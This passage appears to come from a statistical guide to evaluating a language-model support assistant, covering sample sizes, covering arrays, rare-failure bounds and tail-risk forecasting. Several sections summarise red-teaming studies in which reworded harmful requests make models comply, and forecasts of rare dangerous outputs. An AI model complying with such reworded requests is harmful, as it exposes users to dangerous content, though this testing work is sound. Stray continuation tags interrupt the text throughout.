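The design effect is 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of results per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation within groups. For six scenarios with ten variants each, ρ is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 60 results give about as much information as 60/5.5 ≈ 11 independent ones. For one instance run 60 times, ρ is 0.75 and the design effect is about 45, so the 60 results give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

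A tester who ignores the grouping would report ±10 points for every design with 60 calls. In Zhou and colleagues' data, intervals calculated this way were typically half as wide as they should have been for new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as necessary for accuracy on the benchmark's 99 problems alone. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

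Miller also reports that the correct standard error was three times the naive one in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times in MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics problems in several languages. The support assistant's testers would likewise underestimate their standard error if they translated 20 scenarios into three languages and counted them as 60.

The testers can get correct intervals by resampling whole scenarios, as Długosz and colleagues did with mathematics problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases.

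### Instances needed for a given margin

If every scenario appears in one variant and runs once, the results are independent and the design effect is 1. The number of instances is then:

n = (1.96 × s/margin)²

Here s is the standard deviation of a single result, which for pass or fail is √(p(1 − p)).

| Standard deviation of one result | Pass rate | ±20 points | ±10 points | ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
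| 0.5 | 50% | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 16 | 62 | 246 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 9 | 35 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 4 | 16 | 62 |

Estimating a pass rate of 80% with a margin of ±10 points takes 62 instances per cell, or 2,232 calls for all 36 cells of the support assistant's test. The company's original plan of five scenarios per cell, four variants of each scenario and three runs of each variant takes almost as many calls (2,160), but its margin for a cell is ±27 points.

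The table's figures for small numbers of instances are too optimistic, because a pass rate measured on only a few instances doesn't follow a bell curve, especially when the rate is close to 100%. If 13 of 16 instances pass, the simple formula gives an interval from 62% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better for small samples, runs from 57% to 93%.

All of these calculations also treat the scenarios as a random sample of customer requests. If one person invents 62 refund stories, the stories will probably resemble each other more than real requests do, and the calculated margin will be too narrow. Real conversations are a better source, if the company has any.

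### Why published spreads don't fit a cell

Most studies of prompt sensitivity report a spread, which testers have to convert into a standard deviation before using this formula. Dividing Sclar and colleagues' median spread of 7.5 points by 3.1, the factor for ten formats, gives about 2.4 points. With s = 2.4 points, the formula gives 0.2 instances for a margin of ±10 points, which makes a single prompt seem more than enough.

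It is a mistake to apply the 2.4 points to a single pass-or-fail result, which has a standard deviation of around 40 points. The 2.4 points are the standard deviation of a whole benchmark's score, in which most flips cancel. If each score came from 1,000 questions, independent flips could contribute at most √(0.25/1000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. More than half of the variance would then come from formats that raised or lowered the results on many questions together.

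As with Messing's templates, the effect of such a shared shift depends on the size of the test. If 60 instances share one template, adding a standard deviation of 2.4 points raises the cell's margin only from ±10 to ±11 points. For the average over 36 cells that all share the template, it raises the margin from ±1.7 to ±5 points. Testers can make this error negligible, without adding instances, by picking a template at random for each instance.

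### Comparing two levels

To compare calm with distressed customers, the testers could write a separate set of 60 scenarios for each cell. The variances of the two results add up to 2 × 0.16/60, which gives a margin of ±14 points for the difference. They could instead write each of 60 scenarios twice, once with a calm customer and once with a distressed one, and compare the paired results. A hard scenario is then hard in both cells, so its difficulty cancels. Only b and c remain, so the variance is 2 × 0.08/60 and the margin is ±10 points. With separate scenarios, the testers would need 120 per cell for the same margin.

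Miller recommends this kind of matching for comparing two models on the same questions. In his formula, matching lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sets of question difficulties, divided by the number of questions. It therefore narrows the margin only if the difficulties are positively correlated. The cut from ±14 to ±10 points assumes that each scenario's difficulty for the assistant, relative to the other scenarios, is the same in both moods. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be ±12 points.

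With pass-or-fail results, the testers only have to count the scenarios in which the two versions get different results. In the example, about ten of the 60 would differ by chance even if mood had no effect. If the distressed version fails in eight of those ten, the evidence is weak, since ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 11% of the time. A nine-to-one split would be significant at the usual 5% level.

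If the true difference is exactly ten points, about half of all tests with a margin of ±10 points will measure a smaller difference, which will not be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test needs about 125 matched scenarios.

Matching separates the effect of mood from the effect of the story. Wells and Windschitl note that an example that appears in every condition can't be mistaken for the cause of a difference between them. But the words that express the mood are also a sample. If all the distressed versions contain "I'm in tears", the test measures the effect of that phrase, and distress again has a sample size of one. Testers should express distress in as many ways as their customers do. They also can't match every attribute, because changing a scenario's topic from a refund to a password makes it a different scenario.

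### Covering arrays

With many attributes, there are too many cells to test them all. Ten attributes with four levels each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and testing 62 instances in each would take about 65 million prompts.

A covering array reduces this number. Each combination in it is called a row. A pairwise array covers every pair of levels, and stronger arrays cover every combination of three or more levels. The table shows a pairwise array for the support assistant, in which each of the 12 entries under a mood is one row.

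| Topic | Calm | Annoyed | Distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | English | Spanish | Hindi |
| Deliveries | Spanish | Hindi | English |
| Passwords | Hindi | English | Spanish |
| Invoices | English | Spanish | Hindi |

Twelve combinations, instead of all 36, are enough to pair every topic with every mood and every language, and every mood with every language. The reduction grows with the number of attributes. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) shows that six tests cover every pair for ten attributes with two levels each, which have 1,024 combinations. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), generate such sets of tests.

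Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and with four levels per attribute, each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations in all. One row covers 45 of them, so a pairwise array needs at least 720/45 = 16 rows. Sixteen rows are not enough, however, because they would have to cover each combination exactly once. Each row would then share its level of any one attribute with exactly three other rows, and these would have to be different rows for every attribute, because two rows that shared two levels would repeat a combination. The 15 other rows are enough for only five attributes. At 62 instances per row, the test therefore needs more than 16 × 62 = 992 prompts.

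### What pooled rows can support

With 992 prompts in 16 rows, each level of an attribute occurs in about four rows and 248 prompts. If these prompts were independent samples of all the situations with that level, the level's average pass rate would have a margin of ±5 points. But they come from only four of the 262,144 cells with that level, and pass rates differ between cells. If the cells' true pass rates have a standard deviation of ten points, ρ is 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625, the design effect is 1 + 61 × 0.0625 = 4.8, and the margin is ±11 points.

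Testers who want averages for levels should therefore spread the prompts over as many combinations as possible. With one prompt in each of 992 randomly chosen combinations, the margin for a level is back to about ±5 points. Each pair of levels also occurs in about 62 different cells, so the testers can estimate its average to about ±10 points. Putting 62 instances into one row makes sense only if that combination is important in itself.

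An array can bias the comparison of levels. In the support assistant's array, two of the four calm rows are in English and one is in Hindi, while one of the four distressed rows is in English and two are in Hindi. If the assistant's pass rate is 12 points lower in Hindi than in English, its pass rate will appear 3 points lower for distressed customers than for calm ones, even if mood has no effect. The testers can correct this by weighting each language equally within each mood, as long as the difference between languages is the same for every topic.

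Pooling cannot measure an untested cell. The array does not include a distressed customer who writes in Spanish about a refund. If the assistant fails only with that combination, all 12 rows will pass. We can estimate the cell's pass rate from the results for distressed customers, for Spanish and for refunds only if the three effects are additive. Hierarchical models share information across cells more carefully, but they also need an assumption about untested combinations.

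Arif and colleagues explain that covering arrays rest on the assumption that most failures require only a few features to be present together. They also tried to predict the results of untested combinations. If an image classifier is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three disturbances, and the disturbances act independently, it should be right about 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50% of the time under all three. Disturbances often don't act independently, so the researchers trained a second program on tests with one or two disturbances and used it to predict the results of tests with three or four. The aggregate error was below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. That error is for an average over many combinations, so a single prediction can be much further off.

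### Failures that reduced test suites miss

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many failures remain after a reduced suite passes. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images, altering the images in five ways (such as blur) and the question text in five ways (such as typos). Each alteration had four strengths, which makes 400 combinations of an image change and a text change. They ran all 400 and collected 2.6 million responses, so they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

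Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes, and Qwen3-VL answered 658. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 29% of its 540 questions under at least one of the 400 combinations of two changes, and Qwen3-VL failed on 26% of its 658, although only about 0.5% and 0.4% of their individual responses were failures. Among the questions each model also answered correctly under the 25 combinations in which both changes had maximum strength, Qwen2.5-VL still failed on 14% under some other combination, and Qwen3-VL on 11%.

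The researchers then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations. A pairwise array needs at least 25 here, because there are 5 × 5 pairs of image and text changes. The table gives the share of the vulnerable questions each choice exposed.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
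| Order learned from the failures of other models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays found fewer failures than testing the strongest changes first, because failures were concentrated at particular combinations that strongest-first testing reaches sooner. The arrays' lead over random choice may also come partly from strong changes, because the software replaced any planned test that duplicated an earlier input with the strongest untested combination. The support assistant's testers couldn't order their tests by strength, because topics and languages have no strength, but they could start with the combinations in which an earlier version of the assistant failed.

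Chance explains little of the gap. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% happened again. About a fifth of the questions failed under two or more combinations, whereas only 4% to 5% would have if every response had the same small chance of failing. A manual review confirmed 57 of 71 failures. But the 26% to 29% figures, like a worst-prompt score, depend on the number of combinations, which was 400 here. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and gave short answers about images.

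A sample large enough to estimate a pass rate to within ten points may be too small to detect rare failures. If an assistant fails 0.5% of the time in a cell, all 62 instances will pass in 73% of tests.

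## How many instances a cell needs to rule out a rare failure

A failure rate of 0.5% is serious if the support assistant is giving a customer's address to somebody who claims to be her husband, though it would hardly matter if the failures were clumsy sentences about refunds. For serious failures, testers care less about the cell's average than about whether any instance in it fails. No sample can show that none does, but a large enough sample will probably include a failure if the failure rate is above a certain level.

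### The chance of catching a failure

Suppose a share q of a cell's instances fail. A randomly drawn instance passes with probability 1 − q, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − q)ⁿ has to be at most 0.05, which means that n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − q).

| Share of instances that fail | Chance that five instances catch it | Instances for a 95% chance | Calls for all 36 cells |
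|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 | 1,044 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 | 2,124 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 10,764 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 | 107,820 |

The 62 instances needed to estimate a pass rate of 80% to within ten points are thus just enough to detect a failure rate of 5%. A test with that many instances would detect a failure rate of 1% less than half the time.

The 95% applies to each cell separately. If all 36 cells had a failure rate of 5% and the testers ran 59 instances in each, one or two cells would probably show no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in every cell, they would need to run 128 instances in each.

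### What a clean record supports

If all n instances pass, the testers can turn the formula around and ask which failure rates would make such a result surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the answer for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most:

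upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a cell passes all n of its instances, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate, q, at about 3/n. The exact limit solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, and the rule approximates it because log(0.05) is close to −3 and log(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. After 299 passes with no failures, the limit is 1%. After five, the rule gives 60% and the exact formula gives 45%, so small tests need the exact formula.

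In one of Carter and Woolson's examples, up to 31% of patients lose some hearing from a cancer drug. If seven patients receive an additional treatment and all keep their hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Reaching 95% confidence would take nine patients. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence.

The n in the formula must count instances drawn independently from the cell in question. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the rule also works for a subgroup of patients, such as one age group, if n is the size of that subgroup. If the testers run five scenarios in each of the 36 cells and all 180 pass, the average failure rate over the cells is at most 1.7%, but the limit for any single cell is still 45%.

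How much a clean record shows also depends on how well the tester detects failures, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking whenever a study reports no harm. If a judge model notices only 80% of the replies that reveal an address, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and detecting a 5% failure rate takes 74 instances instead of 59.

If one of the 59 instances fails, the testers may repair the assistant and run the same 59 again. If all of them pass, this shows only that the repair works on instances the developers had already seen, so the testers need 59 new instances to establish the 5% limit. If they decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need 93 instances for the same limit.

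### Few instances, many runs

Broadwater treats repeated runs of a prompt as independent trials, which it acknowledges is an approximation. Under that assumption, the formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate for that one prompt, but not for the whole cell.

If a cell passes 95% of the time and its instances follow the pattern Wang found for success rates, their failure probabilities have the distribution Beta(0.05, 0.95), with a mean of 5%. About 79% of the instances then fail in fewer than 1% of runs, while about 4% fail more often than they pass.

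Suppose the testers run 59 different instances once each. Each run uses a newly drawn instance with its own failure probability, so each run has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all 59 pass and the testers miss the problem is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%.

Now suppose they draw one instance and run it 59 times. Its failure probability f is the same in every run, so all the runs pass with probability (1 − f)⁵⁹. Averaging this over the possible values of f gives the chance of missing the problem. For n runs and this Beta distribution, the average is a simple product:

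E[(1 − f)ⁿ] = 0.95/1 × 1.95/2 × 2.95/3 × … × (n − 0.05)/n

For n = 59, the product is 79%. Each factor is the chance that a run passes if all the earlier ones did. That chance is 95% for the first run. Each pass makes it more likely that the testers have drawn an instance that hardly ever fails, so the chance rises to 97.5% for the second run and 99.9% for the 59th. The later runs therefore add almost no information about the cell. It would take more than 10²⁵ runs of a single instance to reach a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

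Designs between these extremes, each with 60 calls, give the following results under the same distribution:

| Instances | Runs of each | Chance of missing the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 12 | 5 | 25% |
| 6 | 10 | 41% |
| 1 | 60 | 79% |

Failure probabilities can differ enormously between wordings of the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each and estimated how often small open models would comply. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A tester would have to run the original about three million times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but the rewording only 15 times. This case is extreme because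 it compares the original with the worst of 25 rewordings. Some rewordings may also have changed the request slightly.

Repeated runs are still the right test for a prompt that the model will receive many times in identical form, such as the text a button in the shop's app sends. In the same study, Phi-4 gave a harmful response to 1% of 313 requests when it always picked the most probable token. With 10,000 runs of each request at a temperature of 1, it did so at least once for 27% of the requests.

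### Searching where failures cluster

"Five nines" means a reliability of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating such a failure rate with a standard error one-tenth its size takes about ten million random instances. Their method needs fewer because failures tend to cluster. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, with slots for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 instances from each. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 fractions that could fill the slot.

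The search for such clusters works as follows:

1. The software draws instances with every value of every slot equally likely, and runs the model on them.
2. It looks at which values occur in the failures and makes those values more likely in the next draw.
3. After ten rounds, it mixes in some instances drawn as in the first step, so that no value disappears completely.
4. It estimates the failure rate by giving less weight to failures on instances that it drew more often than normal.

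Suppose the search ends with 2/7 in half the instances, which is 15.5 times its normal share of 1/31, and leaves the other slots unchanged. If 62 of 10,000 instances fail, all of them with 2/7, each counts as 1/15.5 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 62/15.5/10,000 = 0.04%. Ordinary sampling would have found about four failures in 10,000 instances, giving a standard error of about half the estimate (√4/4), compared with about an eighth for 62 failures (√62/62).

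The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but most were far smaller. Kim and colleagues ran each instance several times and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong. With the most votes used for each model (16 or 24), the median saving over 17 combinations of model and template was 4.6-fold. With the fewest (4 or 8), it was about twofold, and the 156-fold saving almost disappeared. More votes filter out random errors and leave the errors tied to particular values, which are easier to find. They also lower the failure rate, which fell from 0.87% with four votes to 0.095% with 16 for Gemini on that template.

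The published savings are also somewhat optimistic because they use the search sizes that turned out best. The search can't learn until ordinary sampling finds a failure, and at a failure rate of 0.001%, even a round of 100,000 instances has a 37% chance of containing no failures. With eight votes, no instance failed in ten of the 27 combinations of model and template.

Despite the paper's title, its lowest estimated failure rate above zero is 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines rate of 0.001%. For combinations without failures, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.00053%, based on a million draws that reuse stored responses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they stored 16 responses per instance, so a vote among 16 provides only one independent result for each of about 100,000 instances. Counting only independent results raises the limit tenfold, to 0.0053%, which is too high to establish five nines.

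### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They start from the failure probability of each prompt, which contains more information than a single pass or fail. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that for large n, with constants c and d:

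log(−log Q(n)) = c − d × log n

In other words, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. The researchers fit this line to the ten largest probabilities in the test and extend it. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in n, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then fail about 1.7% of the time (10⁻¹·⁷⁸), although running each prompt in the test once would almost certainly have shown no failures.

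The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of these values approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and find that it often fits.

The test of these forecasts used Claude models from 2024 and requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low, meaning they underestimated the risk. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three orders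 of magnitude on average.

Most of these forecasts are about the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any responses. In a smaller experiment, they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its runs.

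The support assistant's testers couldn't use this method with 62 instances per cell. The ten worst instances would make up 16% of the cell, too large a share to represent the extreme end of the distribution, and measuring each one's small failure probability would take hundreds of runs.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for the probability of any harmful response. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings as the test and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request must have had some in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of requests already tested, but provides little evidence about new requests.

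### Prompts outside the population

Kim and colleagues estimate the failure rate for a known list of instances, all equally likely. Failures on instances missing from the list don't affect the estimate. Equal weights can also misrepresent real use. If the support assistant's testers wrote a refund template with a slot for the days since delivery, day 3 and day 30 would count equally. But customers may write mostly near the refund deadline, and if the assistant fails on those messages, customers will see a higher failure rate than the estimate.

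Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and the prompts in later use come from the same distribution. They didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that people may adapt their prompts to the model.

Larger samples can't remove this limitation. Two assistants could behave identically on every prompt the testers could have drawn, while one of them reveals addresses whenever a customer pastes in a forwarded email, which none of the testers' scenarios include. However many instances the testers run, both assistants have the same chance of producing any test result, so no result can be evidence for one over the other. The testers can only be confident about forwarded emails if they test them or have a reason to think they make no difference.

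Testers can still limit the overall failure rate when some real conversations are of a kind the test could never have produced. Suppose these make up 2% of conversations, and 299 instances without a failure limit the failure rate for the other 98% to 1%. Since every uncovered conversation might fail, the limit for all conversations is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, and running more instances can't bring it below 2%. To estimate the uncovered share, testers could check a random sample of 150 real conversations. If all of them are of a kind the test includes, the rule of three puts the uncovered share at no more than 2%, as long as customers keep writing about the same things in the same ways.

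After 59 clean instances, a failure rate of almost 5% is still possible. At that rate, someone who tries 20 different requests from the same cell has a 64% chance of getting another customer's address, even without learning anything from the refusals. Someone trying to get the address also doesn't draw prompts at random, so their chance could be higher.

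## Methods that need fewer model runs

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% in each of the support assistant's 36 cells takes 10,764 calls, and somebody has to write the scenarios and grade the replies. Some methods reduce this work by predicting unmeasured results, and others by moving runs to where they reduce the error most. Each method depends on an assumption about how results are related, and that assumption can be wrong.

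### Filling in untested combinations

PromptEval is a method for tests in which many questions share many templates. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, run only a few of the combinations and predict the rest. Each template gets a number t for how much it helps the model, and each question gets a number d for its difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is:

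p = 1/(1 + exp(−(t − d)))

This is the Rasch model, which is common in educational testing. The table shows its predictions for two templates and two questions.

| Template | Easy question (d = −1) | Hard question (d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First (t = 1) | 88% | 38% |
| Second (t = 0.5) | 82% | 27% |

Anyone who knows three of these percentages can calculate the fourth, because log(p/(1 − p)) equals t − d, and the two templates differ by 0.5 on every question. In practice each run gives only a 1 or a 0, so the software has to estimate t and d from many runs:

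1. It picks a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions that it hasn't yet tried in that template. It repeats this until the budget is gone.
2. It fits t and d to the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. For each template, it adds the real results to the predicted probabilities for all the other questions, and divides by the number of questions.
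4. It sorts the templates by estimated score and reads off the median, the lowest 5% and so on.

According to the paper's abstract, this method gives accurate results for 100 templates on MMLU with only as many model runs as it takes to test two templates in full. The figure in the conclusion is two to four. An average MMLU subject has about 246 questions, so two full runs cover 492 of the 24,600 combinations of question and template, or about five questions per template. If the model's accuracy is 60%, the average of five results has a standard deviation of √(0.24/5) = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The paper's main comparison is with these raw averages, which are easy to beat.

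Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate median performance across templates accurately with 200 runs, but they needed more runs to estimate the performance of the best and worst templates. Their method's advantage over raw averages shrank when they used 20 templates instead of 100. Describing each template by features such as its colons and line breaks, or by a vector that represents its text, usually improved the estimates, because the method could then use results from similar templates.

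The formula leaves out templates that help with some questions and hurt with others, although Sadrieh found that one phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every question. This omission may be one reason the extremes are hard to estimate. Within single MMLU subjects, most of the 15 open models had an average spread of about 10 points over the 100 templates, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. With a variance within questions of 0.08, answers flipping independently on 246 questions would alone produce a standard deviation of √(0.08/246) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. PromptEval fills in missing results with probabilities, which smooths out these flips.

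The support assistant's testers could use PromptEval to compare 100 versions of the instructions that the company puts before every conversation, because all the scenarios share those instructions. It wouldn't help with customers' wording, because each scenario has its own paraphrases. PromptEval also works for a judge's instructions. Maia Polo and colleagues used 2% of the 80,500 possible ratings to estimate how 100 versions of a judge's instructions would affect the scores of four models. The models' ranking changed in 36% of the versions.

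### How many variants to draw

PromptEval needs a fixed list of templates. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many variants to draw when there are too many to list. They use the method of moments, which here means describing a model by the mean and the variance of its scores over all variants. A sample counts as reliable if the chance that either figure is off by more than 0.01 is below 10%. To find the sample size, the tester follows these steps:

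1. Define the ways in which the prompts may vary.
2. Run a reference model through the benchmark 100 times with newly drawn variants, and treat the mean and variance of the 100 scores as the truth.
3. For each n up to 100, take subsets of n scores and calculate how far their means and variances are from the truth.
4. Choose the smallest n at which 95% of the subsets are within 0.01, and test the other models on that many variants.

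The third step makes large samples look more accurate than they are, because a subset of 90 scores contains most of the 100 scores treated as the truth. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the recipe gives 14 variants and the usual formula, (1.96 × 2/1)², gives 16. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the recipe gives 80 and the formula gives 385. The recipe can't return a number above 100 for any model.

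A margin of 0.01 is very loose for an estimate of the variance. A standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, so even an estimate of zero would be within the margin.

The reference runs are also expensive. Lior and colleagues spent $420 on Llama 3.3 70B, their reference model, and between $60 and $100 on each of the four others. They suggest using a cheaper reference model, since Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as the 70B model. But this evidence comes from one pair of models in the same family, and they also found that different models need different numbers of variants on the same benchmark. It is simpler to run the model under test on ten or twenty variants and put the standard deviation into the usual formula.

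Either way, the result covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompt variants. Even when a model's average over variants is known to within one point, its accuracy on new questions can differ from that average by more than one point.

Researchers can check these methods on data that already includes results for many combinations of question and variant, by hiding most of the results and trying to recover them. Maia Polo and colleagues did this with their MMLU runs and with data from Mizrahi and colleagues. DOVE, a large dataset of model predictions that Habba and colleagues released in 2025, could also be used this way. Lior and colleagues used its four kinds of change in their multiple-choice tests: the wording of the instruction, the order of the options, their labels, and the separators between them. A method that does well on such data may still do badly on customers' messages,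 which vary in less regular ways.

### A pilot before the main test

Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every factor the testers think might affect the results. The variances from the pilot go into a formula that predicts each design's error, so the testers can compare designs before running any of them. The table shows the predicted errors for designs on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, each with 141 items. The prompts in the table are versions of the judges' instructions.

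| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Ratings | Standard error relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 141 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1,269 | 51% |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 16,920 | 46–48% |

The second design costs nine times as much as the first and lowers the standard error by 49%. The third costs 120 times as much and lowers it by only about 5% more. It mostly adds repeated runs, which contribute almost nothing to the error, and it still has only three judges. Replacing some items with additional judges would lower the standard error by 9% without raising the present cost.

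These are calculations from the estimated variances, and they assume that the judges' errors differ, since averaging can't remove a mistake that all three make. The human votes in Messing's Chatbot Arena data provide an outside check. Averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges gave marks from 1 to 5, but by only 1.3 points when they picked the better reply.

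On MMLU, Messing's plan uses all 200 questions before adding templates. This roughly halved the error compared with running each question once in one template, but only at larger budgets, where the simpler plan had run out of questions. The template causes less than 3% of the variance, so averaging over templates could hardly have halved an error that included variation from the choice of questions. The halving therefore seems to apply to the error in estimating accuracy on those 200 questions.

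A pilot can also show which tasks need more repeated runs. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) run every task a few times, then give each task further runs in proportion to its estimated standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of runs in which the model solves the task. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.14 for one it solves 98% of the time, so the first gets about 3.6 times as many further runs. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, with 8 to 64 runs per task, this lowered the variance of the average score by 13% to 34% on average.

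Shen and colleagues avoid a bias by fixing the size of the pilot and its weight in the final score beforehand. If they had pooled all the runs of each task instead, a good model's score would come out too high. A task where the model got lucky in the pilot would get few further runs, so the lucky result would keep most of its weight, while many more runs would dilute an unlucky result.

The method reduces only the chance differences between runs, so it doesn't help testers who run each instance once. Using the same rule to divide instances among cells would be dangerous, because cells that rarely fail would get few instances and their failure rates would remain uncertain. With 120 instances and two cells with pass rates of 50% and 98%, the rule assigns 94 to the first and 26 to the second. This is the best division for estimating the average of the two, but if all 26 instances in the second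 cell pass, its failure rate could still be as high as 11%. With an even split, 60 passes out of 60 would lower that limit to 5%.

### Cells that borrow from one another

Five instances are too few to judge a cell alone, but the other 35 cells indicate what failure rates are typical for the assistant. Hierarchical models use this information by treating each cell's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, which they estimate from all the cells together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies such models to AI tests, including tests with little data.

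In a simple version, the estimate for a cell is a weighted average of its own results and the overall rate:

estimate = (w × overall rate + failures)/(w + instances)

The overall rate counts as much as w instances. The software infers w from the data, and the more alike the cells look, the larger w becomes. Suppose 10% of all instances fail and w is 15. Two cells with five instances each then get these estimates:

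| Cell | Failures | Observed rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, delivery, English | 0 of 5 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Distressed, refund, Spanish | 3 of 5 | 60% | 22.5% |

Both estimates move three quarters of the way toward 10%, an adjustment called partial pooling. It is useful because a cell can show a high failure rate by chance. Even if every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 10%, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of the 36 showed three or more failures in five. Averaged over many cells, the pooled estimates will be closer to the true rates than the observed rates are.

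These estimates can be far off for a cell that really is different. Suppose the assistant misreads a Spanish phrase that upset customers often use, so that 60% of the instances in the second cell would fail. The estimate of 22.5% is then much too low, and the model's 95% interval, from about 7% to 42%, excludes the true rate. If failures continued at 60%, the estimate would not reach 50% until the cell had 60 instances. This happens because the 35 ordinary cells lead the model to treat a rate of 60% as almost impossible.

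Testers can make the statistical model more flexible by giving mood, topic and language separate effects, or by choosing a distribution that allows for outliers. Neither change is reliable with five instances. It is safer to report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and to run more instances in any cell where the two are far apart. If the failures are serious, such as revealing an address, someone should read all three replies, whatever the pooled estimate is.

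### When to stop

Testers can also save runs by checking results as they arrive and stopping once they know enough, but stopping because the results look good makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a cell needs a pass rate of 90%, and the assistant's true rate there is 80%. If the testers check only once, after 60 instances, the chance that at least 90% have passed is 3%. If they check after every ten instances and stop as soon as the pass rate is at least 90%, the chance that the cell passes rises to 43%. Most of that 43% comes from the first check, since at least nine of the first ten instances pass 38% of the time.

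A better rule is to stop when the estimate is precise, whether or not the score is good. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the interval narrows to a width chosen in advance. The simple formula based on √(p(1 − p)/n) is unsuitable for this because it gives a width of zero after five passes out of five, which would end the test immediately. The Wilson interval for the same result still runs from 57% to 100%.

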